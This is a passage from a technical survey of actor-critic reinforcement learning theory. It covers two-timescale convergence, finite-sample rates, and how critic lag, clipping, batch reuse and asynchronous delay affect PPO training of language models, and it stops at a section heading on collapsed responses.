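
The critic with $b = 0.1$ has a tenth of the lag of the one with $b = 0.01$, but a slightly larger total error. For small $b$, the mean squared error is about $d^2/b^2 + b\sigma^2/2$, which is lowest when $b^3 = 4d^2/\sigma^2$. The best $b$ is therefore proportional to $d^{2/3}$. If the policy changes more slowly, the best $b$ also falls, but by a smaller factor than $d$, so the lag $d/b$ shrinks in proportion to $d^{1/3}$.

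### Two step sizes

The general theory describes training as two coupled updates, one for the critic's parameters $\phi$ and one for the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + b_t\left[G(\theta_t,\phi_t) + \text{noise}\right], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\left[F(\theta_t,\phi_t) + \text{noise}\right].$$

$G$ and $F$ are the average directions of the two updates, and $b_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the step sizes. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analyzed such pairs by comparing them with a differential equation. The usual conditions on the step sizes are

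$$\sum_t b_t = \sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \left(b_t^2 + \eta_t^2\right) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_t}{b_t} \to 0 .$$

The infinite sums let both sets of parameters move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares limits the total variance that noise can add, so random fluctuations eventually die out. The last condition makes the policy change more and more slowly relative to the critic. For example, steps of $b_t = t^{-0.6}$ for the critic and $\eta_t = t^{-1}$ for the policy meet all three conditions, and the ratio $\eta_t / b_t$ falls from 0.16 at step 100 to 0.01 at step 100,000.

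The ratio matters because, over a stretch of training in which the critic's step sizes add up to 1, the policy's add up to only about $\eta_t/b_t$. The critic can cover a good part of the distance to its target in that time, but late in training the policy hardly moves. In the limit, the critic follows $d\phi/d\tau = G(\theta,\phi)$ with $\theta$ constant and settles at $\phi^*(\theta)$, the best critic for that policy. Over the much longer stretches in which the policy moves, the critic stays close to $\phi^*(\theta)$, and the policy follows $d\theta/d\tau = F(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, as if the critic were retrained to completion after every policy update.

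This argument also requires the critic's training to have a single stable end point for every frozen policy, and that end point to move by no more than a constant times the policy's movement. In the one-number example, $d$ is then proportional to $\eta_t$, and the lag is proportional to $\eta_t/b_t$, which goes to zero.

### Convergence of actor-critic methods

Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used this argument to prove convergence for a critic that estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, as a weighted sum of features. The policy gradient is an average of $Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$, so each of its components is an inner product between $Q^\pi$ and the corresponding component of $\nabla\log\pi$. Any part of $Q^\pi$ that is orthogonal to all the components of $\nabla\log\pi$ doesn't affect the gradient. The critic therefore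 only needs the projection of $Q^\pi$ onto the space these components span, and it can represent this projection exactly if its features include them.

Their theorems assume a finite number of states, policies that keep returning to all of them, features that never become redundant, and the step-size conditions above. If the critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, the gradient of the expected reward comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often with probability 1. If the policy's parameters also stay bounded, the gradient converges to zero. The guarantee is weaker for $\lambda$ below 1 because the critic then bootstraps and settles only near the projection that the policy needs. For any tolerance, some $\lambda$ close enough to 1 brings the size of the gradient below that tolerance infinitely often. Konda and Tsitsiklis still expected smaller values of $\lambda$ to work better in practice because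 the critic's parameters would vary much less.

They also compared their method with one that resets the critic's parameters at the start of every episode. The resetting method is close to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that learns no values. A critic that keeps its parameters can draw on earlier episodes, which stay informative about the current policy only while the policy changes slowly. Their later journal paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, extends the convergence results to more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

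### How quickly the lag shrinks

A guarantee of convergence in the limit does not bound the critic's error after a given number of steps. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave a convergence rate for the version in which the policy and critic each take one step per observed action. The critic is linear and bootstraps from its next prediction. They assume that for every possible policy the critic's training problem has a unique solution, that the states visited settle quickly into a stable distribution, and that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters.

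Let the step sizes be $\eta_t \propto t^{-p}$ for the policy and $b_t \propto t^{-q}$ for the critic, with $q < p$. The mean squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best parameters for the current policy, averaged over the first $t$ steps, is then at most of order

$$\underbrace{t^{-(1-q)}}_{\text{start-up}} + \underbrace{t^{-q}\log t}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{t^{-2(p-q)}}_{\text{movement of the policy}} .$$

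The last two terms match those in the one-number example apart from the logarithm, with noise proportional to $b$ and squared lag to $(d/b)^2$. Noise dominates if the policy is much slower than the critic, but lag from the policy's movement dominates if their speeds are similar.

Slowing the policy also increases a term of order $t^{-(1-p)}$ in the bound on the policy's squared gradient, because a policy that takes tiny steps improves slowly. The best compromise makes $1-p$, $q$ and $2(p-q)$ equal, which gives $p = 3/5$ and $q = 2/5$. The critic's step size is then proportional to the policy's step size raised to the power 2/3, as in the example. With these settings, about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples are enough for at least one policy during training to have an expected squared gradient of at most $\epsilon$ plus a constant multiple of the critic's approximation error. Making $\epsilon$ ten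 times smaller takes about 316 times as many samples.

These step sizes do not satisfy the classical conditions, because the squares of $t^{-2/5}$ have an infinite sum. The theorem of Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore does not cover the fastest schedule in this analysis, and a run with that schedule does not have both guarantees. The new rate was still a large improvement on earlier analyses, which required about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples because the critic started from scratch after every policy update and lost what it had learned about a nearly identical policy.

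*Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and Liang, 2020) proved the same rate for discounted rewards, up to logarithmic factors. The proof separates two effects of a changing policy. The first is the shift in the critic's fixed point, which is how far its best parameters move in one policy update. They move because the new policy visits different states and, in this setup, also changes the critic's features. The second is slow drift, the error that builds up when the target moves while the critic is already behind.

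In one dimension, if the critic is off by $e$ and its target moves a further $d$ away, the squared error grows by $d^2 + 2ed$. When $d$ is small, $d^2$ is negligible and $2ed$ dominates the bound, so the same policy change adds little squared error if the critic is already accurate and more if it is far behind. Xu and colleagues control $2ed$ by first treating $e$ as a constant, which gives a squared error of order $\eta_t/b_t$. They then substitute that bound back into $2ed$ to get a smaller one, and repeating this step brings the bound close to $(\eta_t/b_t)^2$, the square of $d/b$.

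### Equal timescales can also work

These proofs treat every policy step as if it had its maximum size, but the average step is proportional to the gradient, which shrinks to zero as the policy approaches a stationary point. *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) uses this to prove convergence with a constant ratio between the step sizes. In a run of $T$ steps, the critic's step size is $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the policy's is $c/\sqrt{T}$.

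Let $g$ now be the size of the policy gradient, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be constants of the problem. The critic's target moves by at most $k_1\eta g$ per step on average, so the lag is at most about $k_1cg$. A lag of that size changes the policy update by at most $k_1k_2cg$. If $k_1k_2c$ is below 1, this error is smaller than the gradient, and the policy still improves. As it improves, the gradient shrinks, and so does the lag. The argument fails if $k_1k_2c$ is above 1, because the error can then exceed the gradient.

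Random variation in the policy's steps also moves the target, but in all directions, so its effects largely cancel if the target depends smoothly enough on the policy. To show this, Chen and Zhao make the extra assumption that the gradient of the distribution of visited states changes smoothly. The critic's squared error and the squared policy gradient then both fall at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, again down to a multiple of the critic's approximation error. Getting within $\epsilon$ of that level takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, the same order as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on this kind of problem.

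Separated timescales are therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The ratio still matters, because the theorem holds only for $c$ below a threshold. That threshold depends on constants of the task and the policy class, so a developer cannot take a ratio directly from the theorem. The older approach also keeps an advantage, because the single-timescale rates come without a proof that the parameters remain stable and converge with probability 1, as Panda and Bhatnagar (2024) point out in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*.

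### What if the policy learns faster than the critic?

With the step sizes swapped, the policy settles while the critic hardly moves. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) showed in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that this is a valid algorithm of a different kind. The usual arrangement imitates policy iteration, which computes the values of a fixed policy and then uses them to improve it. The reversed arrangement imitates value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the value of the best available action, judged by the current predictions. During training, the critic therefore approaches the values of the best possible policy rather than those of the current one.

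In the earlier example, half the responses through token C succeed and 70% of those through token D do, but the critic predicts 0.8 after C and 0.7 after D. In the usual scheme, the critic corrects the 0.8 before the policy has moved much. In the reversed scheme, the policy first shifts nearly all its probability to C. The critic then slowly lowers its prediction for C toward 0.5, and when the prediction drops below 0.7, the policy switches to D. The policy ends up at D in both schemes, but in the reversed one it mostly produces the worse token until the critic catches up.

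Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges with probability 1 to a nearly optimal policy and its values. They capped how strongly the policy can prefer one action, and raising the cap brings the result closer to the optimum. The proof applies to a critic that stores a separate value for every state, and it assumes that the algorithm keeps updating every state and action. In tests on artificial problems with up to 10,000 states, the two schemes performed about equally well.

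The guarantee is weaker for a critic that has to generalize from one state to another. For a linear critic, Panda and Bhatnagar proved convergence to policies that are local maxima of a perturbed version of the average reward. The critic's mean squared error falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ samples, for any $\delta > 0$. In three standard simulated tasks, the reversed algorithm earned slightly more reward than the others they tried, and in two of them it took about half the training time of ordinary actor-critic. These results show that an algorithm can converge without its critic closely tracking the policy throughout training, but a response that the critic overrates may still do harm in the meantime.

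### A stationary policy can still be a bad one

Most of these theorems guarantee a small gradient, meaning that no small change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected reward by much. A policy can meet this standard and still be far from optimal, even if the critic has no error. If the policy in the example picks C with probability 0.5, the gradient with respect to D's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05. If it picks C with probability 0.999, the gradient is only 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.0002, although the policy succeeds just 50.02% of the time and 70% is possible.

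The critic's approximation error, which is the error that remains even when the critic is fully trained, weakens the guarantee further. Wu and colleagues measure it as the root-mean-square gap between the critic's values and the true values, for the policy where this gap is largest. This error adds a constant term to the bound on the squared gradient, so if the critic has poor features, the theorem may allow a policy whose gradient is far from zero.

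Stronger guarantees require a different update or more exploration. The natural policy gradient corrects for how the policy's parameters determine its action probabilities. When the policy has a separate logit for every state and action, the update multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With $\eta = 1$ and correct values, each update multiplies the odds of D over C by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22, however rare D has become. The policy that picks C 99.9% of the time would reach even odds after about 35 updates. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-timescale version comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible expected reward after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, apart from approximation error.

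But the critic can learn the value of D only from responses that contain it, and this policy writes one such response in a thousand. Khodadadian, Doan and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Time-Scale Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, argue that earlier proofs avoided this difficulty by assuming that every action keeps a probability safely above zero, although an optimal policy may well choose one action every time. In their example with four states and two actions, natural actor-critic without forced exploration ends with a suboptimal policy. Their algorithm replaces a small share of the policy's choices with uniformly random ones and reduces that share over time. When the critic has a separate entry for each state and action, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after about $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples.

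Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, reduced this to $\epsilon^{-2}$, the lowest possible, while keeping the policy and critic on the same timescale. In their analysis, the main obstacle is noise in the critic's updates. They reduce it with a form of momentum that corrects for the change in the critic and policy since the last step, and with a buffer of samples from recent policies. The method needs extra memory because the buffer grows throughout training and the algorithm must keep a second copy of the critic. The proof again covers finite problems and assumes sufficient exploration.

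The rates are easy to misread, because $\epsilon$ does not always measure the same thing. Logarithmic factors are left out below.

| Result | Step sizes | What falls below ε | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Separated | Squared gradient, plus approximation error | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ |
| Chen and Zhao | Constant ratio | Squared gradient, plus approximation error | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
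| Xu and colleagues, natural gradient | Separated | Shortfall from the best reward, plus approximation error | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Khodadadian and colleagues | Separated, with forced exploration | Shortfall from the best reward | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues | Same timescale | Shortfall from the best reward | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

Chen and Zhao's rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ is weaker than the same rate in the last row because it applies to the squared gradient rather than the shortfall. In finite problems with enough exploration, the shortfall is at most proportional to the gradient itself, not its square. Kumar and colleagues calculate that $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the squared gradient corresponds to $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the shortfall.

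### Guarantees for a single run

All the rates in the table are averages over possible runs, and several apply to the best policy along the way or to one picked at random from the run. A developer who trains once and keeps the last policy would want to know that this run will not go wrong later. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, prove a result of this type for a linear critic. After a sufficiently long initial period of $n_0$ steps, the distance between the policy's parameters $\theta_k$ and the optimum $\theta^*$ satisfies

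$$\|\theta_k - \theta^*\| = O\left(\frac{n_0^{3/4}}{k\sqrt{\epsilon_2}} + n_0^{-1/4}\log^{1/4}\frac{1}{\epsilon_1} + n_0^{-1/4}\right) \quad \text{for all } k \ge n_0$$

with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$. This holds for step sizes proportional to $1/t$ for the policy and $1/\sqrt{t}$ for the critic. The bound covers every later step at once, so with high probability the policy enters a region around the optimum and never leaves it. The region shrinks slowly, since halving the last term takes an initial period 16 times as long. The more general theorem behind this formula also includes a term proportional to the square root of the critic's approximation error, which does not shrink at all. In three small simulated tasks, the average distance from an estimated optimum fell steadily over ten runs.

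The result depends on the strong assumption that the expected reward is strongly concave in the policy's parameters, and so has a single peak and no plateaus. The proof also requires the rewards and the policy's gradients to be bounded. Even the choice between C and D violates the concavity assumption. As the policy's preference moves from C to D, the expected reward follows an S-shaped curve from 0.5 to 0.7, which is nearly flat at both ends and bends upward while C is the more likely token.

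## Do the guarantees hold for PPO and for language models?

The classical theorems cover simpler algorithms than PPO, which clips the policy update, reuses each batch for several updates and mixes observed reward with the critic's later predictions. In October 2026, Su and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that allows all three features and a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. Language models violate several of its assumptions, so it does not guarantee that RLHF converges. Its formulas still show how PPO's settings affect the critic's lag and how much that lag can disturb the policy.

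### Two errors that feed each other

In the analyzed algorithm, the policy generates $B$ responses and trains on them for a fixed number of updates. Before each update, the algorithm recomputes the advantages with the current critic. The policy then takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ and the critic takes one of size $b$. The critic's targets are the rewards observed in the batch, so the critic lambda is 1.

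The theorem limits two averages over a run of $T$ updates. One is the squared gradient of the expected reward. The other is the lag, measured as the squared distance between the critic's parameters $\phi$ and the best parameters $\phi^*$ for the current policy. With bars for averages over the run,

$$\overline{\|\nabla J\|^2} \le \frac{E_{\text{policy}} + 4E_{\text{data}} + 4a\left(E_{\text{critic}} + m\sigma^2\right)}{1-\rho}, \qquad \overline{\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2} \le \frac{E_{\text{critic}} + m\left(\sigma^2 + 2E_{\text{policy}} + 10E_{\text{data}}\right)}{1-\rho},$$

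where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the policy's updates. Each $E$ collects several sources of error. In the table, $\kappa$ is a cap on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current policy has moved from the one that wrote the batch. $H$ is the length of a response and $\epsilon$ is PPO's clipping range.

| Term | Source of error | Proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| $E_{\text{policy}}$ | Optimization: the starting policy earns less than the best one | $1/(\eta T)$ |
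| $E_{\text{policy}}$ | Noise in the policy's steps | $\eta$ |
| $E_{\text{data}}$ | Batch reuse: both networks adapt to the accidents of one finite batch | $1/B$ |
| $E_{\text{data}}$ | Policy drift: an older policy wrote the responses | $\kappa(1+\sqrt{H})^2$ |
| $E_{\text{data}}$ | Clipping: some samples drop out of the gradient | $\kappa(1+1/\epsilon)^2$ |
| $E_{\text{critic}}$ | Critic start: the initial critic is wrong | $1/(bT)$ |
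| $E_{\text{critic}}$ | Noise in the critic's steps | $b$ |
| $E_{\text{critic}}$ | Critic targets: they come from a finite batch and an older policy | $1/B$ and $\kappa H$ |

The two bounds are linked because the policy's movement makes the critic lag, and the lag misdirects the policy. If $S$ is the average squared length of the policy's estimated gradient, the proof shows that

$$\text{lag} \le E_{\text{critic}} + mS, \qquad S \le \sigma^2 + 2E_{\text{policy}} + 10E_{\text{data}} + 10a \cdot \text{lag}.$$

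The factor $m$ measures how far the critic's target moves when the policy takes a step, and $a$ measures how strongly the lag biases the policy update. Substituting the second inequality into the first leaves the lag on both sides, and its coefficient on the right, $\rho = 10am$, is the coupling coefficient. If $\rho$ is below 1, solving for the lag produces the factor $1/(1-\rho)$ in both bounds. This factor equals $1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots$, with one term for each trip around the loop. A coefficient of 0.5 doubles the other errors in the bounds, and 0.9 multiplies them by ten.

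Written out for $\gamma = 1$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1600\,\frac{G^2 L_V^2 L_*^2}{\mu^2}\,\left(1-\lambda^{H-1}\right)^2\left(\frac{\eta}{b}\right)^2 .$$

$G$ is again the upper bound on the size of $\nabla\log\pi$. $L_V$ bounds how much the critic's predictions change when its parameters change, $L_*$ bounds how far the best critic moves when the policy changes, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the critic's loss curves around its minimum. Halving the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's divides $\rho$ by four.

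When the actor's lambda is 1, both $a$ and $\rho$ are zero. The critic may still lag, but this can affect the policy's bound only through the variance $\sigma^2$. When lambda is below 1, $\rho$ contains the square of the length factor from the bias bound, so a lambda of 0.95 again offers almost no protection at 100 tokens or more. The length-adaptive rule in *VAPO* lowers $\rho$ even for long responses, but never to zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the largest value that Wei and colleagues tried, the reward has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's advantage, which makes $\rho$ about a quarter of its value at $\lambda = 0$.

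### The step-size schedule

Su and colleagues choose $\eta \propto T^{-3/5}$ and $b \propto T^{-2/5}$, the same exponents that Wu and colleagues use to analyze a simpler actor-critic method. The step sizes stay constant during a run and depend on its planned length. The cap $\kappa$ must shrink at least as fast as $T^{-2/5}$, and the batch size must grow roughly as $T^{2/5}$. The slowest terms, $1/(\eta T)$, $b$ and $(\eta/b)^2$, then shrink at the same rate, so both averages fall as $T^{-2/5}$.

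Under this schedule, the ratio of critic to policy step size grows as $T^{1/5}$, so it doubles when the run is 32 times as long. Because the batches grow too, making both squared errors ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many fresh responses.

### What the bounds imply for tuning

If $\kappa$ is fixed, a smaller clipping range loosens the bound. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the factor $(1+1/\epsilon)^2$ from 36 to 121. The policy has moved just as far, so more tokens may fall outside the narrower range, and clipping can then distort the gradient more. In practice, a narrower range may also reduce the policy's movement, and with it $\kappa$, so we can't conclude from the formula that tighter clipping is worse. For long responses, policy drift is the larger concern. At 1,000 tokens its factor is about 1,060, compared with 36 for clipping at the usual range of 0.2.

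Reusing a batch has a similar trade-off. For a fixed supply of responses, doubling the number of updates per batch halves the optimization term. But the policy may move twice as far from the one that generated the batch. If policy movement is controlled as Su and colleagues do to study this trade-off, the allowance for drift quadruples. A larger critic step reduces $\rho$ and increases the critic's noise, as in the one-number example.

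The condition $\rho < 1$ is sufficient for the guarantee. If it fails, this way of combining the inequalities no longer gives a finite bound, but that does not show that training diverges. Su and colleagues also say that their result does not establish a universal rule that the critic should learn five to ten times faster than the policy.

### Fast and slow critics in toy tasks

Su and colleagues tested how the policy and critic behave together in a task with two binary choices, where the reward is 1 if the choices match. With the constants for this task and $\lambda = 0.5$, the condition requires the critic's step size to be more than about 6.1 times the policy's. They used a ratio of 10, which gives $\rho = 0.375$, and trained 32 times for 8,192 updates. The squared gradient and the critic's squared distance from its target decreased together, averaging 0.00028 and 0.0020 respectively.

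For the same settings, the theorem gives limits of 7.5 on the policy's squared gradient and 35 on the critic's squared distance. These limits are useless because, in this task, the squared gradient never exceeds 0.0023 and the squared distance cannot exceed 3. Su and colleagues calculate a case in which the policy limit falls below 0.0023, but it requires 500 billion fresh responses for a task with four possible responses.

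Their second task is a chain of eight binary choices, with a reward of 1 each time a choice repeats the previous one. The policy's step size was 0.25, and the critic's was either 0.02 or 0.2, so even the fast critic took smaller steps than the policy. With 64 updates per batch and clipping on, the mean squared error was 0.92 for the slow critic and 0.066 for the fast one, but the final returns were almost equal, as the comparison of clipping decisions showed. A random policy earns 3.5 in this task and the best one allowed earns 6.3, so the policy made most of the possible improvement with either critic.

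The slow critic finished slightly ahead of the fast one, perhaps because clipping affected fewer of its samples (3.6%, compared with 5.1%). A third version, which used the exact values at every update, finished at 5.997, just below both. Without clipping, all three finished between 6.029 and 6.037. In this task, a fourteenfold difference in critic error affected the result less than clipping did, and both effects were small.

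We can infer little from this about a task with one reward at the end of a long response. In the chain, as in robotics and Atari games, rewards arrive along the way, so a policy can learn most of what it needs without an accurate critic.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover neural-network PPO in general. One reason is that the main theorem requires a critic that can represent the true value exactly. They also give a version for imperfect critics, which doubles $\rho$ and adds at least $32\,G^2(1-\lambda^{H-1})^2e^2$ to the policy bound, where $e$ is the best critic's largest error at any prefix. With a reward of 0 or 1, the squared gradient can never exceed $G^2/4$, because the average size of the true advantage at a prefix is at most 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens, the added term reaches $G^2/4$ when $e$ is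 about 0.09, so an error of that size by the best critic at a single prefix makes the bound uninformative, even with unlimited data and no lag.

The theorem also requires that, for every frozen policy, the critic's loss be convex in the region that training visits and rise at least quadratically away from its minimum. The minimum must also move smoothly with the policy. These conditions ensure that each critic step reduces the distance to the target. In a neural network, many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions, so distance to one chosen setting may be a poor measure of the critic's error. Su and colleagues note that starting from a fine-tuned language model gives a reason to study the loss near that starting point, but does not make it convex there. They outline an alternative that tracks the critic's excess loss instead of its parameters. To complete it, someone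 would have to show that a small excess loss implies accurate values and that the loss changes slowly enough as the policy moves.

The guarantees require every token's probability to stay above some fixed minimum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that minimum can be at most 0.00001, so the resulting limit on a token's probability ratio is at least 100,000. The batch-reuse term contains the square of this limit, which is at least 10 billion. A smaller proven limit on the ratio would also work, but PPO's clipping does not provide one because it does not stop the ratio from growing.

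A fixed reward is easier to arrange, since a frozen reward model or an automatic check provides one. But the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model changes with every update, because it depends on the current policy's probabilities. Yuan and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their mathematics experiments. InstructGPT kept it, so its critic had to predict a total whose formula changed during training.

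The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps and unnormalized advantages that are recalculated before every update. PPO usually calculates advantages once per batch, and many implementations normalize them. Wei and colleagues trained their mathematics models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

The largest obstacle is the number of possible responses. In the main theorem, the batch-reuse error stays at its maximum until the batch is large compared with the number of possible complete responses. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. A second version of the theorem, for a critic that stores a separate value for each state, uses the number of states instead. But in a language model every prefix is a different state, so the number of states also grows exponentially with length.

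Su and colleagues avoid this explosion in a task where the state records only the time and the previous choice. The number of responses their bound requires then grows roughly as $H^{17}$, where $H$ is the length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by about 131,000.

### Learning rates in practice

Developers of language models usually give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, though the ratio varies widely. *Turn-PPO* (2025), a study of language models that act over several turns, recommends a critic learning rate about 5 to 10 times the policy's and warns that training can otherwise stagnate or diverge. Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent used a ratio of 30 for a 122-billion-parameter model that works in a Linux terminal (*T1*, 2026).

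| Source | Task | Policy learning rate | Critic learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Mathematics | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 2 |
| Wei and colleagues | Mathematics | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 2.5 |
| *Turn-PPO* | Multi-turn agent tasks | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Terminal tasks | not listed | not listed | 30 |

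All of these rewards come from automatic checks or simulated environments, not from reward models trained on human preferences. The rows also differ in model, task and training recipe, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the ratio. Still, a ratio of 5 to 10 is not always necessary, since Yuan et al. and Wei et al. trained successfully with lower ones. Both groups pretrained their critics, which may have left less for the critic to learn while the policy was changing.

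These ratios can't be compared directly with the theorem's threshold because the numbers are on different scales. Multiplying the critic's loss by ten makes its steps ten times as long with plain gradient steps, but barely changes their length with AdamW, which divides the gradient by the gradient's typical size. A ratio of 2 between two AdamW learning rates therefore does not mean $b/\eta = 2$.

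The threshold also depends heavily on the task. For the chain of $H$ binary choices with a shared policy, the constants that Su and colleagues derive guarantee $\rho < 1$ once the critic's step size is about $28H^{2.5}$ times the policy's, or roughly 9,000 times for ten choices and 2.8 million times for a hundred. Much of this growth comes from worst-case constants. The eight-step experiment worked with critic steps smaller than the policy's, although its policy had a separate parameter for each state. To calculate a threshold for a language model, a developer would need to estimate constants such as $L_*$ and $\mu$, which cannot be determined from the learning rates.

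A direct test would change only the critic's learning rate, or only the number of critic steps per policy step, and then measure both the lag and the final policy. Such tests appear to be rare in published work on language-model PPO. Yuan and colleagues kept their learning rates fixed, and both their team and Wei's took one critic step per policy step. The test would need to measure the policy as well as the critic because, as Yang and colleagues warn in their record of failures, a well-calibrated critic does not guarantee a better policy.

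Yuan and colleagues varied the actor lambda while keeping the critic lambda at 1, which gives another test of the coupling. On AIME, the models solved 34.3% of problems with an actor lambda of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. The best setting, 0.99, leaves $\rho$ almost as large as at $\lambda = 0$ in a response of 2,000 tokens. A setting of 1 removes the coupling, so it should have worked best if bias from the critic were the main problem. It did worst, probably because it adds noise to the policy update. Qi and colleagues found the opposite with their different clipping rule, so the best setting depends on the rest of the algorithm.

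### Warming up the critic

Researchers have tested the critic's starting point more directly than its speed. In the theorem, the initial error contributes a term proportional to $1/(bT)$, which shrinks as the run gets longer. But a few hundred bad updates early on may destroy abilities that the policy had at the start, even though they barely change the average over a long run.

Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from a frozen policy before starting PPO. They compared 50, 100 and 150 steps of this pretraining, each followed by 100 steps of PPO with a verifiable mathematics reward. The resulting models solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of AIME problems, respectively. They suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. The evidence for this is weak, since the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was almost the same after 100 steps of pretraining (63.3%)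 as after 150 (63.6%).

*EVPO* (2026) reports two experiments on language models that play Sokoban and FrozenLake, two grid puzzles where the game determines the reward. In one, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy began to learn. In the other, both trained from the start, but the algorithm replaced the critic's predictions with the batch's average reward for the first 50 steps in Sokoban and the first 25 in FrozenLake. Those steps covered the period when the critic's explained variance was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Both changes improved on ordinary PPO in both games.

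The second experiment is more informative because it changed only the critic's influence on the advantages. The critic kept training while the policy moved, so it had no head start. This suggests that the critic's early predictions themselves caused the harm. Neither experiment shows how much lag the policy's movement causes later in training, once the critic has recovered from its poor start.

A fast, well-prepared critic can still learn the wrong quantity. *EasyPPO* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, describes two failures in critic learning that destabilized PPO even with 512 responses per batch. One arises when developers discard responses that hit the length limit. Leaving these responses out of the policy update avoids penalizing unfinished reasoning, but leaving them out of the critic's data as well changes the value it learns to predict. Suppose 40% of the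 continuations from a prefix hit the limit and earn 0, while half of the rest earn 1. The true value is 0.3, but a critic that sees only finished responses learns 0.5. A higher learning rate would not correct this error, because it isn't caused by lag. *EasyPPO* corrects it by discarding overlong responses from the policy update only.

### Delay in asynchronous training

Generating long responses takes so much time that many systems generate the next batch while they train on the last one. Su and colleagues distinguish two forms of this asynchronous training. In one, separate workers calculate gradients with old copies of the policy and critic, and a central server applies them to the current policy and critic. In the other, the trainer uses current parameters but receives responses from an older policy. Their asynchronous theorem covers the first form.

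Old gradients can make a critic unstable even if the policy never changes. The critic in the earlier example closes a fraction $b$ of the gap to the true value at each update. With $b = 1.2$ and no delay, a gap of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and soon vanishes. If each correction uses the gap from one update earlier, the gap goes 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, and the swings keep growing. With a delay of one update, this critic is stable only for $b$ below 1, and with a delay of ten, only for $b$ below about 0.15.

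The theorem therefore caps the critic's step size in proportion to $1/(\tau+1)$, where $\tau$ is the longest critic delay in updates. Delay also strengthens the coupling. When both networks can be one update old, the factor for the lag's effect on the policy is eight times as large as without delay. In a synchronous system, a developer could offset stronger coupling with larger critic steps, but with delay, the cap limits how large those steps can be.

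Old responses do less harm in the one-number example. If the true value rises by $d$ per update and the critic's data are $\tau$ updates old, the steady lag is $d/b + \tau d$. With $d = 0.001$ and $b = 0.01$, a delay of one update raises the lag from 0.1 to 0.101, and a delay of ten raises it to 0.11. A critic this slow already averages over about a hundred past updates, so slightly older data make little difference.

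Yang and colleagues trained their terminal model this way, with a delay of exactly one step. The reward was based on the number of automatic tests the finished work passed. PPO raised the share of tasks solved on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. This shows that a large critic-based system can improve despite the delay, but not how much better it would have done without it.

Yang and colleagues also faced a mismatch between the generation and training software that exists even without delay. Their model sends each token through 8 of 256 subnetworks, or experts, in every layer. Small numerical differences between the two systems can change which experts are selected, so the same parameters may assign a token different probabilities in each system. In PPO, this can look like a change in the policy. They reduced the difference in log-probability between the two systems from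 0.021 to 0.013 by reusing the exact tokens and expert choices from generation.

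## Why does a critic copied from the reward model fail on long responses?

A reward model learns to score finished responses, but a critic has to predict the reward from unfinished ones. Early RLHF projects still started the critic from the reward model, with good results. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that doing this ruined a model that reasons at length before answering. They traced the failure to the critic's starting parameters and its training targets, and proposed a fix for each. Their reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, not from human preferences.

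### How the responses collapsed

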